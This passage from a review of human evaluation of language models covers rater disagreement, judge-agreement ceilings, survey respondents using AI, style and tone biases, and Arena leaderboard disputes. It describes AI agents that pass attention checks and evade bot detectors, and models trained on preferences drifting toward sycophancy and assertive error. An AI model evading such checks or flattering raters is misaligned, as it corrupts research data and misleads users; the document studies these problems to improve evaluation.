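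A majority vote is a poor way to resolve disagreements between raters, because most of them may share a mistake. Discussion is better if somebody brings evidence, but raters can also agree just for the sake of agreeing. Agreement among SummEval's experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second, when they could see one another's earlier scores. Some had presumably noticed mistakes, and others may have deferred to their colleagues. Keeping the original ratings alongside the final ones at least lets readers see how much changed.

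Many questions combine facts and values, including the question of whether a conversation in DICES is safe. Safety experts at the company and the majority of the raters gave different labels to 34% of the 350 conversations. In most of these cases (30% of the total), the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe". The overall label combines matters of opinion, such as whether a joke is hateful, with matters of fact, such as whether a claim is demonstrably false. It also covers company policy, which the experts should know best because they write the guidelines. The 34% alone therefore doesn't show how often the raters had different values from the experts, which perspectivists could see as an equally legitimate view of safety, and how often they missed something.

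It is better to separate factual questions from the rest at the start, so that experts can settle the factual ones and the study can report the full range of opinion on the others.

### The ceiling on agreement with automated judges

Disagreement between raters also limits how well researchers can test an automated judge against them. Suppose scores vary only because the answers differ in quality and each rater adds random error. One rater's reliability, *R*₁, is the share of the variation that comes from quality. It is also the expected correlation between two such raters' scores.

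If *R*₁ is 0.4, quality accounts for 40 parts of the variation in one rater's scores and error for 60. Averaging three raters leaves the 40 parts alone and cuts the error to 60/3, or 20. Quality now accounts for 40 parts out of 60, so the reliability of the average is 0.67. The general rule for *k* raters is the Spearman–Brown formula:

*R*ₖ = *k* × *R*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *R*₁)

A perfect judge would report the quality and none of the error. Its correlation with the raters' average would be the square root of that average's reliability:

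highest expected correlation = √*R*ₖ

For three raters this is √0.67, or about 0.82. The shortfall from 1 comes entirely from the raters. Adding more of them raises the ceiling, but with diminishing returns:

| Raters per answer | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The formulas assume that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors. They also count any bias the raters share as part of the quality being measured.

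Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows how to estimate the ceiling when some items have more ratings than others. The ceiling is √((*V* − *E*)/*V*), where *V* is the variance of the items' average scores and *E* is the part of *V* that is due to error. Dividing the variance of each item's ratings by its number of ratings, then averaging across items, gives *E*. Cumlin suggests using at least 50 items with three ratings each. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) derives an equivalent bound.

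To test the method, Cumlin split existing ratings of speech, films and music into halves and used one half to predict its correlation with the other. The predictions were close to the actual correlations, at 0.80 against 0.80 for one set of speech clips and 0.26 against 0.30 for the least reliable set. None of the ratings were of language model outputs, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on what people are rating.

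A judge's correlation is hard to interpret without knowing the ceiling, the highest correlation it could reach. A correlation of 0.75 is nearly as good as possible if the ceiling is 0.82, but mediocre if the ceiling is 0.98.

Averaging can also make an automated judge look better than people. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge rated chatbot answers for how technical and how helpful they were. Its scores correlated with the average of three people's scores at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, both higher than the agreement between individual people. The paper rightly attributes this to averaging, which reduces individual error. In the example above, two raters would correlate with each other at 0.4, but a judge as error-prone as one of them would correlate at 0.52 with the average of three others. To compare a judge with a person fairly, researchers should test both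 against the same average, excluding that person's own scores.

Four other papers from 2026 report how well judges agreed with people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge classified chatbots' replies to users who had disagreed with them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge decided whether responses broke a given rule in a rubric. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small judges and nine people score 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Narayanan compared a judge with SummEval's two groups of raters.

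| Study | Measure | Judge and people | People and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | Kappa | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Kappa | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Tiwari | Correlation | 0.28 and 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Narayanan, experts | Correlation | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Narayanan, crowd workers | Correlation | 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

In the first two studies, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Both figures, 0.52 and 0.54, are fairly low, which suggests the categories were hard for anyone to apply. Clearer categories might help there, but a better judge wouldn't help much.

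The nine people in Tiwari's study agreed almost perfectly, so rater noise can't explain why neither judge matched them well. Each judge scored every answer three times and gave the same score each time for more than 90% of them. The judges were small, dated models and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, so we can't infer much about the best judges of 2026. The agreement between the people is also surprisingly high for a 0-to-100 scale. The study still clearly shows that a judge can be consistent with itself and often wrong by the raters' standard.

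Narayanan's result is more troubling, because the same judge looks decent or useless depending on which people it is compared with. Making the judge 64 times larger raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowd close to zero. The experts' scores predicted the crowd's no better than the judge did. Both groups' averages were reliable, with ceilings of roughly 0.9, so either group would have passed a check for rater noise. The result covers only one dataset and one family of judges, but it shows that the claim that a judge "agrees with humans" is incomplete unless the paper specifies which humans.

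### Raters who use AI

Some raters may be using a chatbot to do the work. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model for a task that involved summarising text. That estimate is now mainly of historical interest because it came from a single writing task, which is more tempting to hand over than clicking buttons to give ratings. Chatbots at the time could also help with an answer but couldn't easily complete a whole survey alone.

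*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that uses an OpenAI model to take surveys by itself. It adopts an age, income and education, remembers its earlier answers, and types with plausible pauses and spelling mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the simple questions researchers use to catch people who aren't reading. When a question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first digits of pi, it always typed 17. It could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly.

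Westwood showed what was possible but didn't measure how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that claims of an existential threat were overstated and confused several risks. One of them works for Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely to come from AI, but about 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that outsiders couldn't verify the result because Prolific hadn't given them access to its detection tool.

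The best independent estimate comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests caught many of the agents and hardly any of the people. The researchers then ran the survey on seven platforms and counted how many respondents failed at least one of those five. The failure rate was 6% on Prolific, close to the 2.4% among people tested in person, but 20% on Qualtrics' panel and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

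The most effective test for telling human participants from machines checked typing for signs such as an unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Another used questions that are easy for a language model and very hard for a person. A third hid instructions in transparent text that a program would read and a person wouldn't see. Some popular tests were useless because more than 16% of real people failed them and would have been mistaken for machines.

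Zhang and colleagues also asked an expert who knew all the tests to build an agent that could evade them. The agent evaded every test it attempted, but each survey took it 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete, and paid only $1. Cheating this well therefore loses money for now, though that could change quickly as models get cheaper.

These tests may miss people who take the survey themselves but get help from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this kind of help in surveys from mid-2025. They suspected it in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm it. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. People also copy text for other reasons, so 45% is closer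 to an upper limit.

Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any of them had, though few Prolific participants had used it even without that request. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but made the answers worse, perhaps because people who would have pasted an answer typed a careless one instead. Xu and Malkin recommend recording keystrokes and asking participants directly about AI.

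Platforms check participants' identities at enrolment, and Prolific also has its own detection tool. Westwood wants survey companies to be required to prove that their participants are real people, according to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026). Zhang and colleagues call for independent audits of the platforms and advise researchers to keep changing their tests, because knowing the tests allowed the expert's agent to get through. Mechanical Turk, which did worst in all three comparisons, announced that it would stop accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

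Most of this research concerns surveys. Rating studies are harder to protect because a rater who only clicks on scores leaves no typing to analyse. Researchers may therefore want to ask for a written reason every few answers, even if they have no other use for it. They also can't rely on agreement to expose the problem, because raters who all consult the same chatbot will probably agree closely with one another. If researchers then use those ratings to check an automated judge, they will be comparing one language model with another.

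## Influences on ratings other than the quality of the answer

Raters who do their own work and know the subject can still let things unrelated to the criterion affect their ratings. A pharmacist scoring accuracy may give an answer a higher score because it is neatly laid out, or because it matches what she tells her patients. If many raters err in the same direction, averaging their scores won't remove the error.

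### Length and formatting

Raters in a hurry can judge an answer by its length and headings, because these are quicker to see than whether its claims are correct. Long answers also tend to contain more information, so it is hard to tell whether raters are rewarding the length or the content.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. They estimated how strongly each feature of an answer was associated with winning, controlling for the other features and for the model that wrote it. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, which would raise an even chance to about 53%. The same difference in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds.

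These advantages are small in a single vote, but a model that always writes long, heavily formatted answers gets them in every vote. The advantage of bold text fell from 16% after a single message to 3% when people had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. Perhaps people pay less attention to formatting once they have read more, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

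Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, went further and changed the length. They had a model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, then asked 51 practising lawyers to judge them. In side-by-side comparisons, the lawyers picked the document of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against an expert's rubric, the one of higher intended quality got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, and scoring the documents took more than twice as long as comparing them.

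The better documents were usually longer, so the apparent advantage of comparisons could have come partly from length. The researchers therefore regenerated the weaker documents to reverse which document in each pair was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of the new pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. The lawyers weren't necessarily wrong to favour long documents, because covering exceptions takes words. But the result makes the comparisons look like a much weaker test of legal quality.

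In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical cases were systematically longer and tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria. Answer B, the long, kind and wrong reply about the missed tablet, would fit this pattern.

### Adjusting rankings for style

Researchers can try to remove the influence of style after collecting ratings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment for style on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. The adjustment controls for length and markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold text. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the adjusted ranking has been the default view of the site's leaderboard since May 2025.

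The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model, which otherwise explains votes only by the difference between two models' ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + γz))

Here *z* is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much more bold text A has, and γ is the weight that voters seem to give it. Both γ and the ratings are estimated from the same votes. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's answers always have one standard deviation more bold text. With γ at about 0.10, the weight found on Compar:IA, A would win about 53% of votes. An unadjusted ranking would put A about 18 points ahead, on a scale where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. The adjusted ranking would rate the models equally, because the bold text accounts for A's extra wins.

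The adjustment can change rankings a great deal. When Zilinskas and colleagues controlled for formatting, length and language together, 36 of 116 models moved by ten places or more. In July 2026, switching on the control for length and formatting on Compar:IA's live leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable because it matches what they already thought, so Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with seven independent tests of capability. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all seven. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the main test didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so the comparison doesn't settle which ranking is better. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both.

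The formula does not account for why an answer is long, so it treats answer A's line about checking the leaflet the same way as answer B's reassurance. If better models write longer answers because they cover more, controlling for length removes some of their real advantage. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extend the method to emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* and acknowledge the same problem, since positive answers may also be better.

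The weights also vary between sets of votes. *RSI Arena* estimated the weight for length at 0.17 in one stage of its voting and 0.39 in another, though the lower estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Researchers therefore shouldn't reuse a correction from another study. Correcting for style also can't reveal that B's advice is wrong.

### Assertive tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) showed that this can distort ratings even when raters are asked directly about factual accuracy.

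Crowd workers gave overall scores from 1 to 5 to 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, using whatever standard they thought important. Most of the texts came from four language models, and the rest were existing reference texts. Other workers checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, and the researchers estimated how much each kind lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the user's request mattered much less, so texts could get a good average score despite containing a fair number of these errors.

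In a second experiment, the researchers gave five models hidden instructions to write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language, or gave them no instruction about style. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table shows the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as containing a factual error.

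| Style requested | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% |

By the researchers' count, assertive answers were about twice as likely as cautious ones to contain a factual error. The crowd workers marked errors in fewer than a third as many of these answers as the researchers did. Cautious answers were probably more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

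The crowd workers marked fewer errors than the researchers regardless of tone, even though they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of more than £13 an hour. That implies they typically spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and so had little time to look anything up. Better-paid or slower raters might rely less on tone.

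The researchers themselves judged only about 60 answers per style, and they acknowledge that their judgements weren't strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between the assertive and cautious answers is large, and the two groups of raters disagreed about its direction.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between ratings of assertiveness and overall quality, so training a model on quality scores may also make it more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models of similar rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence because the models also differed in other ways.

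All these models are now obsolete, but more recent work is consistent with the earlier findings. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), which had people evaluate chatbot answers over three rounds, reports that people became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. Neither that study nor *Preferred, Not Safer* compares confident and cautious versions of the same claims, so they don't show how much tone alone sways people who rate current models.

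Asking workers to check for errors before they give an overall score can make the score follow the errors in the answer more closely. Hosking and colleagues found this when they compared overall scores from workers who had checked for errors with scores from workers who hadn't. But the workers could only look for errors they were able to recognise, and a list of errors draws attention away from anything not on it.

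### Fluency taken for truth

An answer can be easy to read without sounding very confident. In *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) review psychological research showing that people are more likely to believe statements that are easy to process. They link this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities.

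Hosking and colleagues found signs of a halo effect when they included answers that a model had written for a different question. Such answers are irrelevant but no less likely to be true. Workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. They seem to have assumed that an answer that was bad in one way was bad in others too.

The same study gives less support to the idea that simple wording earns trust, because the crowd workers found about as many factual errors in the simple answers as in the complex ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea, since modern models write smoothly in either style, but it suggests that fluency involves more than short words.

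To remedy this, Elangovan and colleagues propose splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one. Answer B would become something like "many people miss a tablet", "take the missed tablet now" and "then carry on as normal". This list leaves out the kind wording, and a pharmacist can quickly see which claims are wrong. Researchers often skip this step. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine had used opinion scales to assess whether answers were factually correct and complete.

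Checking claims separately is slow and requires someone who knows the facts or can find them. It also misses omissions, such as a failure to mention that insulin is an exception, unless the checker has a rubric.

### Agreement with the rater's opinions

Someone who has always taken a missed tablet as soon as they remembered will probably like answer B, because it agrees with what they already do. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's beliefs. It is somewhat reasonable, since people who are usually right about a subject have some reason to doubt an answer that contradicts them. But it makes the rating depend partly on what the rater already believed.

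In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher quality ratings to chatbots that took their side in a quarrel. Of the studies above, this is the clearest evidence that siding with raters can improve their ratings. The withdrawn GPT-4o update shows that a developer can miss the problem. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sharma, Tong and others, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which found that training models to satisfy preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy.

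To measure raters' bias toward answers they agree with, researchers could record raters' opinions before showing them any answers, then compare the scores from people who agreed and disagreed with each answer. If a chatbot's ratings are much lower among people it contradicts, its average mostly reflects how often it happened to agree with the raters. Hiding the model's name or shuffling the answers won't remove this bias, because it comes from the content of the answers.

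For advice about a personal dispute, a study could add raters who have no stake in it. They are less likely to reward flattery, but they can't say whether the advice met the user's needs, so it makes sense to report their ratings and the user's separately.

### Order of presentation

Raters can use the first answer they read as the standard for the next one, which is an example of anchoring. If model A always appears first, any advantage or disadvantage of that position becomes part of its score. Elangovan and colleagues recommend shuffling the order of the tasks and the positions of the answers within each comparison. With shuffled positions, a slight bias toward the left-hand answer benefits each model about half the time.

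In the Compar:IA data, the answer labelled A won 49.94% of the votes, so Zilinskas and colleagues found no sign of position bias. They note that this fits the balanced way the dataset was built. The figure is therefore good evidence about whether position swayed voters only if the label still matches the answer's position on the screen.

Shuffling the answers stops their order from favouring either model on average, but it doesn't reduce the effect of order on each judgement. A single judgement can still be wrong because of which answer the rater read first. This matters little over 100,000 votes, but in a study with 20 comparisons, one model could easily get the better position more often by luck. In small studies, it is safer to show each pair in both orders, to different people.

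### Fatigue

Tired raters have more reason to rely on shortcuts such as judging an answer by its length. They may also skim, as some raters making pairwise comparisons did in Popp and colleagues' study. But there is little evidence on how much this changes ratings. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* names fatigue and overload as one of the field's four main problems but does not estimate their effect.

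Ratings vary a good deal even when nobody is tired, which may make fatigue hard to detect. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65% of users changed their rating when asked about the same item again, even after a short time. Ratings near the middle of a scale tend to be the least stable. To detect fatigue, researchers would have to show that raters become less consistent, or that their scores drift, as a session goes on. They could repeat a few answers early and late in each session and compare the changes with those over a similar interval at the start.

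Showing each rater the answers in a different random order at least prevents one model's answers from always being rated when raters are tired. Shorter sessions reduce fatigue, but the study then needs more sessions or more raters, each of whom has to learn the instructions. The review also recommends rating each criterion in a separate pass, to stop one judgement from influencing another. This conflicts with keeping sessions short, because raters have to return to the same answer several times.

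### Expectations about the model

People usually know which chatbot they are using and have heard something about it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested whether this knowledge affects people's ratings. They recruited 162 people in the US and gave each person a weak, middling or strong model from either OpenAI's GPT family or Anthropic's Claude family. The strongest were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

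Before starting, participants saw a page with a model's name, its release year, its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, and a comparison with others in its family. For a third of participants, the page described the model they were about to use; for another third, a stronger model; and for the rest, a weaker one. Participants then used the actual model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and turn sets of letters into funny acronyms.

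The page changed their impressions before they had typed a word:

| Description of the model | Expected usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Perceived intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

After the three tasks, people who had seen an overstated description lowered their ratings on average, and people who had seen an understated one raised them. The gap between the two groups' ratings narrowed but, according to Morabito and colleagues, did not close.

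The paper doesn't report a statistical test of the remaining gap, although much of its argument depends on it. Still, the study's design makes the gap more interesting. Of the 54 people with an overstated description, 36 were using one of the weakest models and none had one of the strongest. The understated group had the reverse pattern, so it should have given higher ratings after use if those ratings had depended only on the models.

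The description had no detectable effect on the quality of participants' work, as scored by GPT-5. Scores rose with the true strength of the model (a standardised coefficient of 0.44), but the coefficient for the description was 0.14, which could easily be chance.

The quality of participants' work also did not predict how their impressions of the model's usefulness and intelligence changed (coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11, respectively). Whether they said the model had met their expectations did predict these changes (0.47 and 0.50), as did how much more confident they had become in working with it (0.47 and 0.36).

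There are two reasons to doubt that people rate the experience and ignore the results. First, a person who has just said a model exceeded expectations will tend to raise their opinion of it, so the link between those two answers is partly built in. Second, the judge measured quality poorly. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.30 with the combined scores of three people, while a judge as accurate as a single person would have reached about 0.4. Errors in the quality scores make any link between quality and impressions look weaker than it is, though the same scores did differ between strong and weak models.

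Morabito and colleagues also didn't correct their *p*-values for the number of tests. The initial difference in perceived intelligence (*p* = 0.0009) would remain significant after most corrections, but the difference in usefulness (*p* = 0.029) would not be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after a simple correction for two tests. The models are also old by late 2026 standards. People may now have firmer opinions about the best-known chatbots, and a single page might not change those as easily.

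The study is good evidence that a description can change people's first impression of a chatbot, and weaker evidence that the effect lasts. The experiment didn't test whether the effect extends to the preference data behind public leaderboards, although Morabito and colleagues apply their conclusion to that data. Participants saw a model's name, used one model and rated it by itself, whereas voters on sites such as Compar:IA compare two models and learn the names only after voting. The finding applies more directly to ratings inside a named product, or to a company's survey of staff about a tool it has just promoted to them.

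Hiding the name is the obvious remedy, and it matters for automated judges too. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges favoured answers labelled as human over those labelled as a language model's, and almost never mentioned the label when explaining their choice. People may be even more susceptible, since *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that such labels biased people's judgements of faulty arguments more than they biased language models'. People's confidence hardly varied with the label, so asking raters how sure they are probably wouldn't reveal the bias.

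But raters may guess what researchers have hidden. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), most participants used clues such as punctuation and bullet points to guess which of two scientific texts a language model had helped to write, though they weren't very certain. Telling one chatbot from another is probably harder, but a regular user of one might recognise its style. About 19% of the Compar:IA votes came from people who had chosen the two models themselves, so they knew which models they were comparing, even if they couldn't tell which had written each answer.

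When researchers cannot hide the model's name, Morabito and colleagues suggest asking raters a few questions to measure their expectations and adjusting the analysis for those expectations. This would take little effort, though the questions might make raters think more about the model's reputation.

### When style is part of what people value

Whether style's effect on a rating is a bias depends on the criterion. Bold text shouldn't affect a score for accuracy, but putting "skip the missed tablet" in bold might make an answer more useful to a patient who needs to find that instruction quickly.

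There is evidence that many people want longer answers and are not merely misled by length. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and only 7% asked for a shorter one. People who asked for shorter answers more often also gave length less weight when they rated other conversations. A correction that treats every reward for length as an error would override a preference that some participants stated openly.

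The Compar:IA votes suggest that people's response to formatting may also depend on what it is used for. Bold text was associated with winning when the request was for advice or a summary, where it can pick out the main point. In translations, where bold text has no obvious purpose, the estimated association was negative, though too uncertain to rule out no effect. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword and call this analysis exploratory.

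People may prefer a format that helps them less. Elangovan and colleagues describe an old experiment in which people preferred a two-level computer menu to a one-level menu, although they worked much faster and made fewer mistakes with the one-level version. Similarly, a confident tone is useful if the model uses it only when its answer is likely to be right, but in Hosking and colleagues' experiment the confident answers were wrong more often.

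To test whether formatting improves an answer or only raises its ratings, researchers could give some people answer A as plain text and others the same words with the key instruction in bold, then ask both groups to rate the answer and say when they would take their next tablet. If the bold version gets higher ratings and its readers name the right time more often or faster, the formatting has made the answer better. If only the ratings rise, a study of usefulness should treat the difference as bias.

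## Making the rating situation resemble real use

Even a rater who manages to ignore length, tone and reputation is judging an answer for its own sake, which chatbot users seldom do. Someone who asks a chatbot about a missed tablet wants to know whether to take it, while the rater wants to score the answer fairly and move on to the next one.

### What a rating session leaves out

Raters usually judge answers to someone else's question. A rater who reads "I forgot yesterday's tablet, what now?" can't tell which medicine it was, how worried the writer felt or what they already knew. Many sessions also end after one answer, so the rater never finds out whether the chatbot would have corrected itself if the person had replied, "But it's six in the morning, isn't the next one due soon?"

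Raters have no stake in the result either, since they earn the same whichever answer they choose. This gives them little reason to look up the leaflet. They also give their score before anyone has acted on the advice. Someone who followed answer B and felt ill might want to lower a high rating, but the study would already be over.

Most raters don't know the right answer, which is quite realistic, because people often ask chatbots about things they don't know. But unlike a rater, a user who doubts medical advice can call a pharmacist, and may discover later that the advice was bad.

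Realism matters most for human-centred criteria, such as usefulness. More realism doesn't always make a rating better. For example, a pharmacist can check accuracy without resembling an ordinary user.

### From fixed texts to ordinary life

Researchers can close some of these gaps, but each step towards ordinary life gives them less control and usually costs more per participant.

| Method | What becomes realistic | What researchers no longer control | Main costs |
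|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of fixed outputs | At most, the text | Very little | A few minutes of a rater's time per answer |
| Conversations on the rater's own topic | The question and the follow-ups | The topic, so they have no prepared answer key | Live access to the models, and enough people to cover many topics |
| Task trials | The need to use the answer | What people type and how they read the reply | Hours of participants' time, a comparison group and someone to mark the results |
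| Effects in ordinary life | The stakes and the consequences | Almost everything except who gets the model | Months of follow-up, and evidence that the model is safe enough to use |

Reiter describes how researchers used several of these methods to evaluate a program that summarises doctor-patient consultations for the patient's record. They asked doctors to rate, from 1 to 10, how easy it was to write up their notes in the ten minutes available. They also had doctors mark errors, such as a summary that listed no family history of bowel problems and then mentioned the father's colon cancer. In a laboratory, they timed doctors correcting the summaries. When they put the program into real use, they found that doctors spent 9% less time on their notes on average, with slightly fewer errors.

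Only the last method could have produced the 9% figure. But that figure came from comparing times before and after the program was introduced, so anything else that changed in between may have contributed. Timings also depend on the software's interface and the doctors' training and working habits, so a developer can't credit the whole saving to better text.

Task trials can regain some control by using old cases. In another study that Reiter describes, doctors and nurses saw patient data from five years earlier as a chart, a computer-written summary or a doctor's summary, and recommended what to do. The researchers could score the recommendations without putting any patient at risk. The doctors' summaries led to the best recommendations, and the computer's summaries worked about as well as the charts.

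Studies of ordinary life can show that a promising idea doesn't work. In one study, researchers sent some smokers a letter of advice that a program had tailored to their questionnaire answers, and sent others a fixed letter or a simple thank-you. Six months later, the researchers asked who had stopped smoking and checked the replies with saliva samples. The fixed letter had worked at least as well as the tailored one. People reading the letters side by side might well have preferred the tailored one because it was about them.

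Popp and colleagues estimated that comparing four models on a 1-to-5 scale would cost €169, with raters paid €12 an hour. At that rate, paying the 23,404 people in HUMAINE, who each spent about 15 minutes talking about topics they chose, would cost about €70,000. A trial of AI coding tools by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, paid 16 developers $150 an hour for 246 tasks of about two hours each, or roughly $74,000 in total.

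### Public voting on Arena

Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes from unpaid visitors who ask their own questions. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor can continue with the same pair or vote for one of them. After a vote, the site reveals the names and picks new models for the next message. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to choose the answer that best fits their needs, so the vote records a preference.

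Arena's *FAQ* describes the voters as AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Anyone can vote, but nobody recruits voters to match the wider population. Only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the rankings, which Arena calculates with the Bradley–Terry model. Voters get no official guidance or correct answer to compare with, and they usually vote before they could have acted on the models' advice.

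Arena's ratings moved closer to ordinary use in 2026. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains that since March the site has turned 10% of ordinary conversations with a single chatbot into comparisons, and that it began to count those votes in May. These conversations tend to involve longer and harder requests. The votes also showed two biases that Arena had not seen before. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to its calculation to correct for both.

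Qualities that voters can't see are harder to correct for. Arena's *Product Changelog* records that in July 2026 the site added an optional ranking that accounts for factual accuracy. An automated system searched the web to check more than two million claims from real conversations, and Arena estimated that 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Models' accuracy and human preference scores had only a weak positive correlation.

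By default, the optional ranking gives accuracy a weight of 25%. The system compares the accuracy of two answers by averaging the estimated probability that each claim in an answer is true. Suppose answer B makes three checkable claims and one is false. Its average would be about 67%, and answer A, with no false claims, would score higher on accuracy. If B added nine harmless true remarks, its average would rise to about 92%, but its advice would be just as dangerous. The system also skips anything that isn't an objective claim, so it might never check an instruction such as "take it now".

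Agent Arena, a leaderboard the site launched in June 2026, relies less on votes. It ranks models on longer tasks by what happens during real sessions, such as whether users download the files or object to the work. These records are closer to outcome measures, but their validity also needs checking. Until the end of September, the score for steerability (how well a model follows corrections) counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. A model therefore couldn't score without first making a mistake, and making more mistakes gave it more chances. Arena now scores every turn it can judge.

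### The dispute over *The Leaderboard Illusion*

A high Arena ranking is good publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million comparisons and 243 models, and argued that Arena's practices gave a few large companies an unfair advantage.

Their main complaint was that a company could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, see how each one scored and publish only the best result. For January to March 2025, the researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

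Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are equally good. Each measured score, β̂, is partly luck, because it depends on which votes a version happened to get. With *N* versions, the expected value of the highest score is greater than the expected value of any single one:

E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂ₖ], for *N* ≥ 2

If luck typically moves a score by 10 points, the top scorer among ten identical versions will score about 15 points too high on average, and the top scorer among 27 about 20 points too high.

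To demonstrate the effect, Singh and colleagues secretly entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the better of two scores benefits from the noise.

The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of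 votes against the lower-rated model, and a 100-point lead to about 64%.

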